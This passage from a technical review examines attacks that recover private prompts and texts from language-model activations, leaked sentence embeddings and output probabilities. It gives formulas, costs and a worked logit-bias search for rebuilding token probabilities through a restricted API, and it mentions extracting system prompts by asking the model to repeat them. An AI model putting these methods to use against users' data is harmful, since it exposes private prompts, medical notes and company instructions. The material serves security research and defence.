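An attacker who has the matrix that produces vocabulary scores can do better than the low-budget attack on the model's final activations. Applying that matrix to each of Phi-3.5's final activations identified the next token in the prompt 44.3% of the time, while the low-budget attack's recovery rate was 39.3%. At layer 2, the same method worked less than 1% of the time because activations that early haven't yet turned into predictions.

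### What a failed inverter proves

Other teams have trained similar inverters and concluded that prompts are harder to recover from deeper layers. Ramesh, Murugaiyan and Dass (2026), in *Unveiling the Depth-Performance Dilemma in Split-Federated Fine-tuning of LLMs*, trained neural networks to recover input tokens from the activations of Llama-3-8B and three sizes of GPT-2. They recovered nearly all the tokens from the first 40% of the layers and none from the last 10%, and concluded that activations in those last layers carry negligible recoverable information about the input.

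That conclusion doesn't fit the 94.1% that Luo, Yu and Xiao recovered after the last layer of a 36-layer GPT-2, which shows that the information was still present there. An inverter can fail simply because it is too small or had too little training data. A recovery rate of exactly zero is also suspicious, because always guessing the most common token would score a few percent on ordinary text. Either the score was rescaled or the inverter hadn't even learned to guess the most common token.

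The small amount of paired data probably also explains the modest leak in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*. Paired data can show a server which tokens the activations correspond to, even without the user's embedding table. The paper assumes the server lacks this table and claims that it therefore cannot tell. In the paper's experiment on Mistral 7B, an attack with about 1,100 labelled activations recovered about 59% of tokens when the user's machine ran two layers and 35% when it ran eight. Those examples could cover at most 1,100 of the roughly 32,000 tokens in Mistral's vocabulary, so the figures are better read as a minimum.

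### Treating activations as a foreign language

Dong and colleagues trained an inverter to write out the whole prompt, an approach that Luo, Yu and Xiao avoided. They started from T5-base, an open Google model of the type used for translation. Its encoder reads an entire input sequence, and its decoder writes the output one token at a time. In this attack, the encoder reads the activations instead of text.

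T5's encoder expects vectors of its own width and in its own coordinates, so the team put a projection module φ in front of it. The module converts each activation separately, and the recovered prompt is

x̂ = T5(φ(a₁), φ(a₂), …, φ(a_N))

Adding this module improved F1 by 32.81% on activations from the middle of GPT-2. The Raspberry Pi attack of Alhalawani and colleagues also uses T5-base, but its input is a single activation vector, so a two-layer network expands that vector into 48 vectors that take the place of a sentence.

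Dong and colleagues first trained their inverter on Instruction-2M, a collection of short instructions, using activations from the middle layer of Llama-3.1. The results below required only one pass through the data.

| Test prompts | Average length | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-2M | 26 | 61.4% | 96.9 |
| NoRobots | 89 | 13.0% | 65.8 |
| SyntheticGPT | 177 | 0% | 72.9 |

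On prompts like its training data, the inverter did far better than Token Basis Selection, which had an F1 of 69.1 on the middle layer of Llama-2 using the exact weights. The target models differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that paired data can be more useful than the weights to an attacker with a poor search method.

The team attributes the drop on the other two collections to prompt length and a change in the kind of text. Length can't be the only cause, because F1 was higher on SyntheticGPT than on NoRobots even though SyntheticGPT's prompts are twice as long. Length seems to matter more for exact match, which fell to zero.

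For longer prompts, a new inverter was trained on the 9,485 texts in NoRobots and tested on the 100 longest prompts from each of two collections. Cutting the training texts at 256 tokens worked better than cutting them at 128, 512 or 1,024. The inverter began to produce prompts only on the third pass through the data. After ten passes, a version trained for Llama-3 reached an F1 of 88.8 on mental-health questions, not far below the 97.9 that the best attack with known weights achieved on the longest of those questions.

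On coding problems, the inverter produced nothing meaningful, and further training didn't help. One prompt asked for a database query and included a table of student scores. The inverter reproduced much of the English request but filled the table with markers for unknown symbols. Dong and colleagues attribute the failure to training data that contained little similar text. The choice of T5 may also have contributed, since its vocabulary lacks curly brackets and a few other symbols common in code.

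A larger target was no harder to invert. For Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers, an inverter trained on texts of up to 512 tokens scored 90.8 on mental-health questions and recovered 2% of them exactly. It scored 60.4 on coding problems, but that score overstates how well it recovered them, since BLEU was only 0.21.

The inverter also makes different mistakes from a gradient search, which tends to leave stray foreign words in the middle of a sentence. The inverter writes clean English but sometimes drops whole sentences, usually from the middle or end of the prompt. These omissions are harder to spot than stray words because the remaining text reads normally.

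### Using an inverter on a model it never saw

An inverter can also work on a related model without retraining. For mental-health questions, the Llama-3.1 inverter achieved an F1 of 78.6 on Llama-3's activations, close to its score on Llama-3.1's.

An inverter is less sensitive than a gradient search to small errors in the activations, probably because it was trained on each token in many contexts and learned to map all the resulting activations to that token. If the new model's activations are off by less than context normally shifts them, the inverter still predicts the same token.

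This matters for an attacker without query access to the target, who could train an inverter on the public base model, where generating training pairs takes only computing time, and use it on the secret derived model. Dong and colleagues tested only the reverse, transfer from the later model to the earlier one, and only on two models with closely related weights. Transfer also did not help with unfamiliar text. On coding problems, F1 was 40.6 and BLEU was 0.02, so the output had many of the right words but in a very different order.

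### Queries, text and computing time

Luo, Yu and Xiao estimated what their queries would cost at the prices that OpenAI and Google charged for text in December 2024. Neither company's service returns activations, so the estimates only indicate what a split-inference operator might charge. The table shows the estimates for Phi-3.5 at GPT-4o's price. The estimates at Gemini 1.5 Pro's price are half as high.

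| Attack | Tokens sent | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Matching text | 2,396,963 | $5.99 |
| Mismatched text plus synthetic sequences | 73,152,443 | $182.88 |
| One query token per vocabulary entry | 32,064 | $0.08 |
| Sixteen query tokens per vocabulary entry | 513,024 | $1.28 |

An attacker who doesn't know what victims write about pays 30 times as much, because each synthetic sequence may be hundreds of tokens long and yields only one example, of its last token. But $183 is a small sum for an inverter that can recover any number of prompts. The volume of traffic may be a bigger obstacle, since an operator could notice a user sending 73 million tokens of nonsensical text.

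Dong and colleagues' results suggest that training a translation-style inverter doesn't take much data, at least for an attacker who starts from a pretrained model. Luo, Yu and Xiao had rejected such inverters partly because of the amount of data needed to train one. If the NoRobots training texts are about as long as the test texts, all 9,485 come to about 840,000 tokens, roughly a third of what the classifier used. At the same price, the queries would cost about $2. The Raspberry Pi attack used 2.7 million pairs, each of which would have required a query if the weights had been secret, but each pair contained only one activation for an entire prompt.

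Neither team gives training times. The six-layer classifier is the lighter of the two designs, and Luo, Yu and Xiao used a server with four data-centre GPUs. Once trained, either inverter recovers a prompt quickly, whereas Token Basis Selection can take tens of thousands of gradient steps per prompt. But the attacker has to train a separate inverter for each layer it targets.

### Why the text matters more than the weights

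Dong and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain why an inverter depends on its training text. Given activations a, the probability that the prompt was x is

p(x | a) ∝ p(a | x) p(x)

The factor p(a | x) depends on the target model, and the inverter learns p(x), the prior probability of the prompt, from its training texts.

If an attacker knew F exactly, p(x) would hardly matter, because only one prompt produces the leaked activations and p(a | x) would be zero for every other prompt. This is why SipIt can recover strings of random tokens. An inverter only approximates F, so several prompts seem compatible with the same activations, and it outputs the one most like its training texts. If those texts were all general instructions, it will assign a low probability to a table of student scores.

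The classifier learns only what each token's activations look like, not which sentences are plausible, so an attacker can prepare it for any subject by training it on text that covers the whole vocabulary. Synthetic sequences provide this coverage without any knowledge of the victim. Because the classifier doesn't rely on plausibility, it would probably be better than T5 at recovering passwords and account numbers, although neither study tested these separately.

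Noise and similar defences weaken the two inverters to different degrees. But changing the model's weights and keeping them secret does little to stop either, as long as the attacker can still query the model.

### Checking a guess with another query

According to Dong and colleagues, an attacker usually can't check a recovered prompt because it doesn't have the original. But an attacker with query access can run the recovered text through the target and compare the new activations with the leaked ones. The two sets should match, apart from rounding, up to the first wrong token. A single query would therefore show whether the recovery was perfect and, if not, where it first went wrong.

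The attacker could then try the classifier's next few choices at that position and query again. A token-by-token search requires only the value of F for each guess, which the attacker can get by querying the model.

Neither study reports trying this, but existing figures allow a rough estimate of the cost. Vocabulary matching tried about 100 candidates per position when the target model itself ranked them. At that rate, recovering a 50-token prompt would take 5,000 queries and about 127,500 tokens if each query resends the text so far, or about 32 cents at GPT-4o's price. A public model would rank the candidates somewhat less well, but a trained classifier could greatly shorten the list. The number of tokens grows with the square of the prompt's length, so a 1,000-token prompt would take about 50 million tokens without a classifier.

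If this works in practice, an attacker who can still query the model could correct most of the errors left by the classifiers, which recover 80% to 90% of a prompt from deep layers. An attacker who collected pairs earlier but has since lost access would have only the classifiers' guesses.

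## Aligning unknown embeddings with a known model

An attacker who can no longer query the target has a fixed number of pairs of text and vectors, or none. Most research on this case studies attacks on sentence embeddings, because companies store millions of them in databases, and a database can leak without the encoder (the model that computes the embeddings) or the documents. The attacker usually picks a public encoder, finds a map from the unknown embeddings to that encoder's embeddings, and then recovers the text with an inverter built for the public encoder.

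### Vec2Text and its need for queries

Vec2Text, the starting point for much of this work, does need queries. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained one model to turn an embedding into a rough guess at the text and a second model to correct the guess. With φ for the encoder and e for the leaked embedding, the attack looks for

x̂ = arg max cos(φ(x), e)

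which is the text x whose embedding points in the direction closest to e. In each round, the attacker runs the current guess through the encoder. The corrector receives the guess, its embedding, the leaked embedding and the difference between the two, and writes a new guess.

The corrections greatly improve recovery. Morris and colleagues trained their attack on 5 million Wikipedia passages and tested it on 32-token texts embedded by GTR, an open Google encoder. The first guess was never exactly right, although its token F1 was 67. Fifty rounds of correction raised exact match to 40.6%, and keeping several candidate texts in each round raised it to 92%. On OpenAI's ada-002 encoder, the full attack recovered 60.9% of 32-token texts exactly but only 8% of texts averaging 81 tokens. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) replicated the attack on GTR and reached a BLEU score of 49.4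 out of 100 after one round of correction, close to the original 50.7.

Morris and colleagues estimated that querying a model to embed 5 million documents of 70 tokens each cost only $35 in 2023. But the attacker also needs new queries for every text it inverts. If it loses access to the model after training, it can make only a first guess at each text.

### Copying the encoder from leaked pairs

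Huang, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack*, ruled out queries altogether. Their attacker has 8,000 leaked documents with their embeddings and uses them to build a surrogate encoder, which is a public encoder followed by a small trainable adapter. For a batch of N leaked texts, let the rows of P be the target's embeddings and the rows of S the surrogate's. The training reduces

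MSE(P, S) + (1/N²) ‖Q_P − Q_S‖²

MSE is the mean squared difference between the entries of P and S. Q_P and Q_S hold the cosine similarity between every two texts in the batch, computed from each encoder's embeddings. The first term moves each text's embedding to the right place, and the second preserves the embeddings' positions relative to one another. Training also uses a discriminator, a classifier that learns to distinguish the target's embeddings from the surrogate's, and adjusts the adapter until the classifier can't tell them apart.

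The attacker can then run any amount of public text through the surrogate and train a text decoder on the results. Huang and colleagues tested this on ada-002, Sentence-BERT and Sentence-T5, using Wikipedia questions, film reviews and news. They scored the recovered text against the original with Rouge-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. On a scale of 0 to 100, the attack scored 10 to 22, compared with 5 to 15 for a decoder trained only on the leaked pairs.

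These scores are low, and they drop further with fewer pairs. On the Wikipedia questions, with Sentence-BERT as the target, Rouge-L fell from 19.3 with 8,000 pairs to 13.7 with 500. The choice of public encoder had little effect on the scores, so the attacker doesn't need to know which encoder the victim used.

The same attack did far better on hospital notes. With 4,000 leaked pairs, it recovered 98.8% of patients' ages and 79.1% of diseases from the first sentence of each note. In the paper's three examples, the recovered sentence matches the true one except for a synonym or two, such as "past" for "history" and "worsening" for "increasing". Such errors are strange for a decoder working from an approximate embedding. The team also enlarged its training data by having a language model reword leaked sentences, with a two-word limit in the prompt. Near-copies of the test notes in the training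 data would produce similar output. This is only a suspicion, but results this far above the attack's usual scores need replication.

### Fitting a linear map

The adapter may be more complex than necessary. In *ALGEN*, Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025) trained a decoder for the embeddings of FLAN-T5, an open Google model, using 150,000 public sentences. Training took three hours on one GPU and used no data from the victim. They used the leaked pairs only to fit a matrix W that converts the target's embeddings into FLAN-T5's.

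Put the target's embeddings of the leaked texts in the rows of V, and FLAN-T5's embeddings of the same texts in the rows of A. The attacker wants VW to be as close to A as possible, so it minimises the total squared error ‖A − VW‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives VᵀVW = VᵀA, and therefore

W = (VᵀV)⁻¹VᵀA

In the earlier example with a rotated model, two pairs were enough because the relationship was exact. Suppose instead that three leaked texts have these embeddings:

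| Text | Target's embedding | Attacker's embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (−1, 1.3) |

A quarter turn fits the first two texts but sends the third to (−1, 1), so no matrix fits all three. Multiplying out the formula:

VᵀV has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2)

VᵀA has rows (−1, 2.3) and (−2, 1.3)

W has rows (0, 1.1) and (−1, 0.1)

This W sends the three texts' embeddings to (0, 1.1), (−1, 0.1) and (−1, 1.2). Each is off by 0.1, whereas the quarter turn got two right and missed the third by 0.3. If another leaked embedding is (2, 1), the attacker converts it to 2 × (0, 1.1) + (−1, 0.1) = (−1, 2.3) and gives that to the decoder.

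The formula breaks down when there are fewer pairs than the target's embedding has entries, because VᵀV then has no inverse. The standard fix is the pseudoinverse, which picks the smallest W among the many that fit equally well. This choice has an odd consequence when only one pair has leaked. If the target's embedding of the known text is v and the attacker's is a, any other leaked embedding u becomes

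uW = (u · v / ‖v‖²) a

With a single pair, the decoder receives a multiple of a, the known text's embedding, for every text in the database. The attack reaches a Rouge-L of about 10, which Chen and colleagues call partially successful. Most of that score probably comes from the decoder writing ordinary English, because it scored 7 when they gave it random vectors.

The attack clearly works with 1,000 pairs. The table shows Rouge-L scores for two kinds of text. The last column shows the harder test, where the decoder was trained on web text but the victim's database contained search passages.

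| Encoder attacked | Web text | Search passages | Search passages, decoder trained on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 itself, no map needed | 54.2 | 54.5 | |
| T5 | 45.8 | 29.3 | 21.8 |
| GTR | 38.3 | 19.2 | 15.3 |
| Multilingual T5 | 43.4 | 25.5 | 19.3 |
| Multilingual BERT | 39.9 | 21.3 | 17.2 |
| OpenAI ada-002 | 41.5 | 24.2 | 19.1 |

OpenAI's newer 3-large encoder scored 41.3 on web text. Vec2Text scored below 20 when it had only 1,000 pairs to train on.

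Chen and colleagues think the decoder limits the attack, since it scores only 54.2 even on FLAN-T5's own embeddings. That explanation is reasonable for web text but not for search passages, where the decoder did just as well on FLAN-T5's own embeddings but scored only between 19 and 29 on mapped ones. For search passages, the map must account for more of the loss than the decoder does.

The attack also missed most specifics. On web text, its F1 score was between 20 and 24 for names, places, dates and other entities overall, and between 11 and 15 for dates alone. An attacker would learn roughly what a document is about and occasionally which organisation it mentions.

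### Queries without a trained inverter

Zero-shot inverters don't need to be trained for the encoder they attack. A language model writes candidate texts, and the attacker steers it towards texts whose embeddings are closest to the leaked embedding. This usually recovers the gist of a text, but the attacker has to run the encoder on the candidates.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Zero2Text*, combine this idea with a linear map. As *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) explains, the attacker queries the target's encoder with candidates and uses the answers to keep refitting a map from its own encoder's embeddings to the target's. It can then score further candidates on its own machine. The fit uses ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ on large entries:

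W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

The rows of X are the attacker's embeddings of the candidates, the rows of Y are the target's embeddings of the same candidates, and I is the identity matrix. The added term guarantees that the inverse exists, so the attacker can start with very few pairs and improve the map as queries come in.

Kim and colleagues criticise earlier alignment attacks for assuming that the attacker has text from the victim's field. The criticism applies even to the test that Huang and colleagues call out-of-domain, where the public text came from casual conversations but the 8,000 leaked pairs came from the same collection as the texts under attack. Zero2Text does not rely on this assumption, but it requires the attacker to have query access.

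An attacker without that access can still use a zero-shot inverter by first translating the leaked embeddings into the embedding space of an encoder they run themselves and can query without limit.

### Translating without any pairs

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) learned to translate between the embeddings of an unknown encoder and a known one, using embeddings of different texts from each. Their method, vec2vec, trains a network F₁ to translate unknown embeddings into known ones and a network F₂ to do the reverse. The two networks share a middle section, so both kinds of embedding pass through a common representation.

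With no pairs to show what the right translation is, the training relies on indirect requirements:

- Discriminators shouldn't be able to tell translated embeddings from real ones, either in the final space or in the common representation.
- Translating an embedding there and back should return it unchanged, so the training reduces ‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖².
- The dot product of any two embeddings should be the same before and after translation.
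- Passing an embedding through the common representation and back into its own space should also return it unchanged.

None of these is enough alone. For example, a translation that swapped every sports article with a cookery article could still meet the round-trip requirement. When Jha and colleagues removed the round-trip requirement, the dot-product requirement or the discriminators on the common representation, the translator failed completely.

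They trained on a million embeddings from each encoder, made from 64-token Wikipedia passages. To test a translator, they took 8,192 new texts, or 800 for tweets, and measured how often a translated embedding was closest to the correct text's true embedding. The next table gives this percentage for some of their encoder pairs.

| Translation | Wikipedia | Tweets | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|
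| Granite to GTR | 99 | 99 | 60 |
| GTR to GTE | 93 | 96 | 12 |
| GTR to E5 | 84 | 53 | 1 |
| E5 to GTR | 82 | 80 | 1 |
| GTE to Stella | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The perfect scores in the last row are not evidence that the method works, because GTE, Stella and E5 all derive from BERT, and their embeddings of the Wikipedia texts match at least 99% of the time without translation. The other 14 translations are between encoders with different origins. These scored between 82% and 100% on Wikipedia, which is high for a method that uses no pairs, but only between 1% and 60% on medical records, where half scored 12% or less.

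Jha and colleagues describe the translator as robust on unfamiliar text, partly because the cosine similarity between translated and true embeddings stays high. When GTR embeddings were translated to E5, the similarity was 0.83 on Wikipedia and 0.82 on medical records, but the share of correct matches fell from 84% to 1%. A baseline that matched almost nothing correctly on Wikipedia also scored 0.83. E5's embeddings evidently all point in roughly the same direction, so a high similarity is weak evidence that a translation is accurate.

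The medical test also made the attacker's task easier in one respect, because the translator had trained on the unknown encoder's embeddings of Wikipedia. An attacker with a stolen hospital database would have to train on embeddings of hospital text alone and guess what kind of public text to compare them with.

Jha and colleagues ran a zero-shot inverter on translated embeddings of 50 Enron emails and asked GPT-4o whether each output revealed anything about the original. For some pairs of encoders, as many as 80% of the outputs did, but this test is easy to pass. For example, an email to John about trades on a certain date became "future transactions may await John G...". Identifying patients' diseases from a list was harder. For encoders of different origins, one of the attacker's ten best guesses was right for 9% to 36% of patients, compared with 76% to 100% when the attacker had the true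 embeddings.

The method needs a lot of leaked data too. In one test, given a million embeddings from the unknown encoder, it matched 92% of texts. With 50,000 embeddings it matched 81%, and with 10,000 only 1%. Training is also unstable, so the team kept the best of several runs. An attacker would have to choose among runs without any known matching pairs to check them against.

Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, replaced the adversarial training with something much closer to codebreaking. The procedure sorts each pile of embeddings into clusters, which should correspond to recurring topics, and computes the similarity S between every two clusters in the same pile. It then looks for the matching π of clusters in pile A to clusters in pile B that maximises

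Σᵢⱼ S_A(i, j) · S_B(π(i), π(j))

If football is close to rugby and far from tax law in one pile, the matching clusters in the other pile should be arranged the same way. The attacker uses the matched clusters as landmarks and describes every text by its similarity to each one. The attacker then pairs texts in pile A with the average of similar texts in pile B, and fits a rotation to these approximate pairs. Applying the rotation to pile A lets the attacker find better matches and refit the rotation, and the attacker repeats this 50 to 100 times.

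Dar reports that this procedure matches or beats vec2vec's translations using 60,000 embeddings and an ordinary processor. If so, the translation between these encoders is close to linear, and almost anyone could carry out an unpaired attack. But the procedure assumes that both sets of embeddings cover the same mix of subjects. If one set comes from medical records and the other from Wikipedia, their clusters may have no correct matching.

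### How similar separately trained models are

These methods can work only if unrelated encoders arrange texts in similar ways. Jha and colleagues base their method on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that large models converge on a shared arrangement whatever their design. They claim to have confirmed a stronger version, in which an outsider can learn to translate between two models' embeddings without paired embeddings of the same texts.

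More recent measurements are less favourable. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects common similarity scores for the effects of a model's width and depth, and then finds little evidence that models share an overall arrangement, though items that are close neighbours in one model still tend to be neighbours in another. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that agreement weakens as the test gets stricter. Of 204 pairs of models, 196 showed significant overall agreement at a tolerance of 0.001, but only 123 did at 0.0001.

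An attacker's matrix W applies the same map to the whole embedding space. If two models match only in which texts they place close together, one rotation can't align all their embeddings, and the map will work best near the texts used to fit it. This could explain ALGEN's losses on search passages and vec2vec's on medical records, although neither study tested it.

The measurements are consistent with vec2vec's success on Wikipedia because they partly concern image models, while the Wikipedia test used small text encoders built for similar tasks. When Jha and colleagues tried CLIP, which is trained on images and captions, correct matches fell to between 0% and 72%.

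Encoders may also line up because of how they are trained. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) studies models that learn from positive pairs, or two views of the same thing, such as a photograph and its caption. In an idealised setting, it proves that separately trained models differ only by a rotation if their pairs relate the same underlying states of the world and each training problem has a single solution up to rotation. Otherwise, how far the models can differ depends on how badly the pairs disagree. Text encoders often learn from pairs too, such as a question and the passage that answers it, but the theorem doesn't cover them. Generative language models learn by predicting the next token, so this argument gives no reason to expect their activations to line up in the same way. The best evidence for generative models is still McCann's nine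 tiny Pythia models, which differed by a rotation but had identical designs.

### From sentence embeddings to token activations

An attacker with a generative model's activations gets one pair per token, so a 1,000-token document supplies as many pairs as ALGEN took from 1,000 texts. These pairs are less varied than pairs from separate texts, and they match one to one only if the attacker's model splits the text into the same tokens.

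The map also has to be more accurate than it does for sentence embeddings. Vec2vec's best average cosine similarity in the Wikipedia test was 0.92, which puts two vectors of length 1 at a distance of √(2 − 2 × 0.92) = 0.4. An error of that size may not matter for learning only that an email is about trades, and it is small enough that an attacker can pick the right text from 8,192 unrelated ones. But sentence embeddings track meaning, so "send the results to Dana" and "send the results to Dave" could easily be closer together than that. None of these tests required an attack to tell such texts apart.

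An imprecise map may be enough at early layers, where activations cluster by token. If the map puts an activation in the right cluster, a classifier trained on the attacker's own model could identify the token.

*Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) fits linear maps between the activations of different language models, using about 1.55 million token pairs from 4,000 exam questions. It then tests whether the second model can answer exam questions from the translated activations. The maps work near the last layer but fail at every shallower depth tested. These failures suggest that an attacker would have difficulty, since split inference usually leaks activations from earlier layers. But a map could fail this test and still preserve which token the user typed.

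*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) uses a more flexible map that can draw on several layers of one model to reconstruct a layer of the other. A detector for false statements built for one model worked on another through this map, even when the two models came from different families. The method required both models' activations for the same prompts, and the study did not try to recover text.

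An attacker could also average a prompt's activations into one vector and use the sentence methods directly, but the results can look much better than they are. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that the averages for almost any two words had a cosine similarity of about 1, because a single early token has activations so large that they dominate the average. The attacker would have to leave out the first position for a high similarity to be meaningful.

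An attacker with no pairs may do better on early layers than the sentence results suggest. Dar points out that matching individual words across languages is easier than matching sentences, because a vocabulary is a closed list and word frequencies give extra clues. Early activations have both advantages, as in the comparison with a substitution cipher. Jha and colleagues tested vec2vec only on embeddings of whole texts, so we don't know whether a large set of unlabelled activations is enough to read a prompt.

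## Recovering prompts from outputs instead of activations

An attacker who can't see a model's activations may still see its outputs, which are the replies it writes and sometimes the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens. The prompt they want to recover is often a system prompt, a set of instructions that a company puts in front of every user's message. The attacker can make the model process a system prompt as often as they like by sending it ordinary messages, but they may see only one reply to another user's prompt.

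The model computes its outputs from the final activation at the last position. An attacker who sees only outputs therefore does not see the activations at any earlier position of the prompt. More information may be lost when the model turns that last activation into probabilities and picks a token.

### Inverting one set of probabilities

In *Language Model Inversion* (ICLR 2024), Morris, Zhao and colleagues first checked whether next-token probabilities still depend on distant words. They replaced one word near the start of 100 Wikipedia texts with a synonym and compared the probabilities later in the text. A standard measure of the difference, which gives most weight to likely tokens, soon fell towards zero. But many of the stored probabilities still differed, mostly for unlikely tokens, which have almost no effect on what the model writes.

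To extract this information, the team trained T5-base, the translation-style model that Dong and colleagues later used on activations. They split Llama 2's 32,000 log-probabilities into 42 pieces and passed each through a small network, so that T5 could process them like 42 words. The training prompts came from Instruction-2M and had at most 64 tokens.

The inverter recovered 26.6% of test prompts exactly from plain Llama 2 and 23.4% from its chat version, with token F1 scores of 77.8 and 75.8. It often reproduced the form of a question but got the names wrong. For example, it reconstructed a question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* as one about J.D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*.

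Accuracy fell on unfamiliar prompts. For the chat version, exact match was 8.2% on coding prompts and 6.6% on a collection of helpful and harmful requests. Accuracy also fell when an inverter trained on the 7-billion-parameter chat model was used on larger models from the same family. Its F1 was about 43 on both the 13-billion and 70-billion versions.

An attacker who can add text to the hidden prompt can also ask the model to repeat it. The best such request recovered 61.5% of coding prompts exactly from plain Llama 2, compared with 10.5% for the inverter. No request recovered any prompt exactly from the chat version.

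### Rebuilding the probabilities through a restricted API

Few companies return a probability for every token. Morris and colleagues consider several levels of access. An API might return all the probabilities, only those of the most likely tokens, or the probability of any token the user names. It might instead return only text, with or without a setting called logit bias, which lets the user add a number to a token's score.

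Logit bias is enough to rebuild the whole distribution from text. The attacker sets the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so that the model always picks the token with the highest score. Suppose "the" has the highest score, 9, and "spirit" has a score of 6.2. The model will switch to "spirit" once its bias exceeds 2.8, and the attacker can find that threshold by searching:

1. Try biases of 1, 2 and 4, doubling until the model picks "spirit", which happens at 4.
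2. Try 2, halfway between 0 and 4. The model still picks "the", so the threshold is between 2 and 4.
3. Try 3, then 2.5, and keep halving the range until it is narrow enough.

The threshold is the gap between the two tokens' scores. Repeating the search for every token gives all the scores relative to the highest one, which is enough to calculate the probabilities. At ten queries per token, rebuilding one distribution from Llama 2 would take 320,000 queries.

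The attacker could instead sample many replies and count the tokens, but unlikely tokens would almost never appear. On a simulated API, the search needed fewer queries than sampling to produce useful scores.

The inverter did much worse with partial distributions. When the team replaced some of the probabilities with an average value, recovery was poor unless almost all the real values remained. A separately trained inverter, given only the text of one reply, recovered none of the chat model's prompts exactly, although its F1 was 65.1.

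### Why a few thousand probabilities are enough

Most of the 32,000 probabilities turn out to be redundant, as Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, show. Let h be the final activation, with D entries, and let wᵢ be the row of the output matrix that produces the score of token i. The token's probability is

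pᵢ = exp(wᵢ · h) / Z

where Z is the sum of the same exponential over the whole vocabulary. Comparing two tokens removes Z:

log pᵢ − log pₖ = (wᵢ − wₖ) · h

The attacker picks one reference token k and computes this difference for D other tokens. The result is a list of D numbers,

z = Ah

where the rows of A are the differences wᵢ − wₖ. If A has an inverse, z contains exactly as much information as h. Since h determines every probability, so does z, and the compression loses nothing.

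A model with five tokens and activations h = (h₁, h₂) might give the tokens scores of h₁, h₂, 0, h₁ + h₂ and 2h₁. If h = (log 2, log 3), the exponentials of the scores are 2, 3, 1, 6 and 4, which add up to 16, so the probabilities are 2/16, 3/16, 1/16, 6/16 and 4/16. The first two tokens are two and three times as likely as the third, and the logarithms of those ratios are the entries of h. The first three probabilities also determine the other two, because the fourth token must be 2 × 3 = 6 times as likely as the third, and the fifth must be 2² = 4 times as likely.

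For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, 4,097 probabilities are enough in theory. In practice, Nazir and colleagues use about 100 more and choose the tokens at random, because some tokens have nearly dependent rows, which would leave A without a usable inverse.

An API that gives out this many probabilities therefore gives out the model's final activation at the last position, in unknown coordinates. The attacker doesn't know A, just as they wouldn't know the rotation of a rotated model, but an inverter trained on the target's outputs can learn to allow for it. (The same structure also helps attackers steal the output matrix itself.)

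The theorem also suggests another explanation for the poor recovery from partial distributions. A few thousand suitable probabilities contain all the information in the complete distribution, so the information was probably still there. The inverter may have done poorly because it was trained on complete distributions and then given ones filled mostly with an average value.

### Following the reply for several steps

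PILS (prompt inversion from logprob sequences), an attack by Nazir and colleagues, compresses the distribution at each step of the reply and gives the whole sequence to a T5-base inverter. Because compressed distributions require fewer probabilities, the attacker can collect more of them. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, Nazir and colleagues estimate that each step takes about 4,600 probabilities instead of 100,277, so an attacker could cover 21 steps with fewer probabilities than the older method used for one.

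They compared it with the single-step attack and with output2prompt, a text-only attack. In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) trained output2prompt to read 64 replies to the same prompt. The table gives the percentage of exact matches for the chat version of Llama 2.

| Attack | Instruction-2M | Coding prompts | Helpful and harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
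| Single-step attack of Morris and colleagues | 23.4 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| output2prompt, text only | 21.1 | 16.9 | 1.2 |
| PILS, 1 step | 24.3 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| PILS, 16 steps | 40.5 | 23.4 | 6.6 |
| PILS, 32 steps | 47.0 | 59.6 | 11.9 |
| PILS, trained on 32 steps and given 64 | 51.1 | 60.5 | 13.0 |

The paper's headline gain, from 17% to 60%, was on coding prompts. Some of that gain may come from more training data rather than from using probabilities as well as text, because PILS was trained on about 2 million prompts and output2prompt on 30,000.

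Much of the gain also comes from seeing more of the reply. Giving the 16-step inverter 32 steps, with no further training, raised exact match on coding prompts from 23.4% to 56.7%. Chat models tend to restate the request, and an attacker who sees only the text would see these clues too. When asked for a Python script "to find the average of numbers stored in an array", Llama 2 began by describing a script that "finds the average of numbers stored in an array". In another case, the inverter became confident about "afraid" only after the model had produced "fear".

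The results were weaker on Llama-3.1's chat version. With 32 steps, PILS recovered 32.6% of Instruction-2M prompts and 21.6% of coding prompts exactly. Nazir and colleagues suspect that the newer model's safety training makes it harder to invert.

### Probabilities transfer badly to other models

If the attacker can't run enough prompts through the target to train an inverter, they may try one trained on another model. The single-step attack requires both models to have the same vocabulary. PILS needs only enough shared tokens, and Llama 2 shares 24,184 with Mistral. The attacker takes the target's log-probabilities ℓ for the shared tokens and looks for an activation x of the known model that would best reproduce them:

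minimise ‖W_shared x − ℓ‖²

Here W_shared contains the known model's output rows for those tokens. The attacker then computes the known model's probabilities for x and gives them to the inverter.

The 16-step inverter worked poorly on models it wasn't trained for. On Instruction-2M, its F1 was 84.2 on the Llama 2 model it was trained for, 47.4 on the 13-billion-parameter version and 37.7 on Mistral. The text-only output2prompt had an F1 of 61.0 on Mistral, despite having much less information. Nazir and colleagues think their inverter relies on features specific to one model. Different models often write similar answers to the same question, but the scores behind those answers can differ in ways that the least-squares fit doesn't correct.

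### Working from text alone

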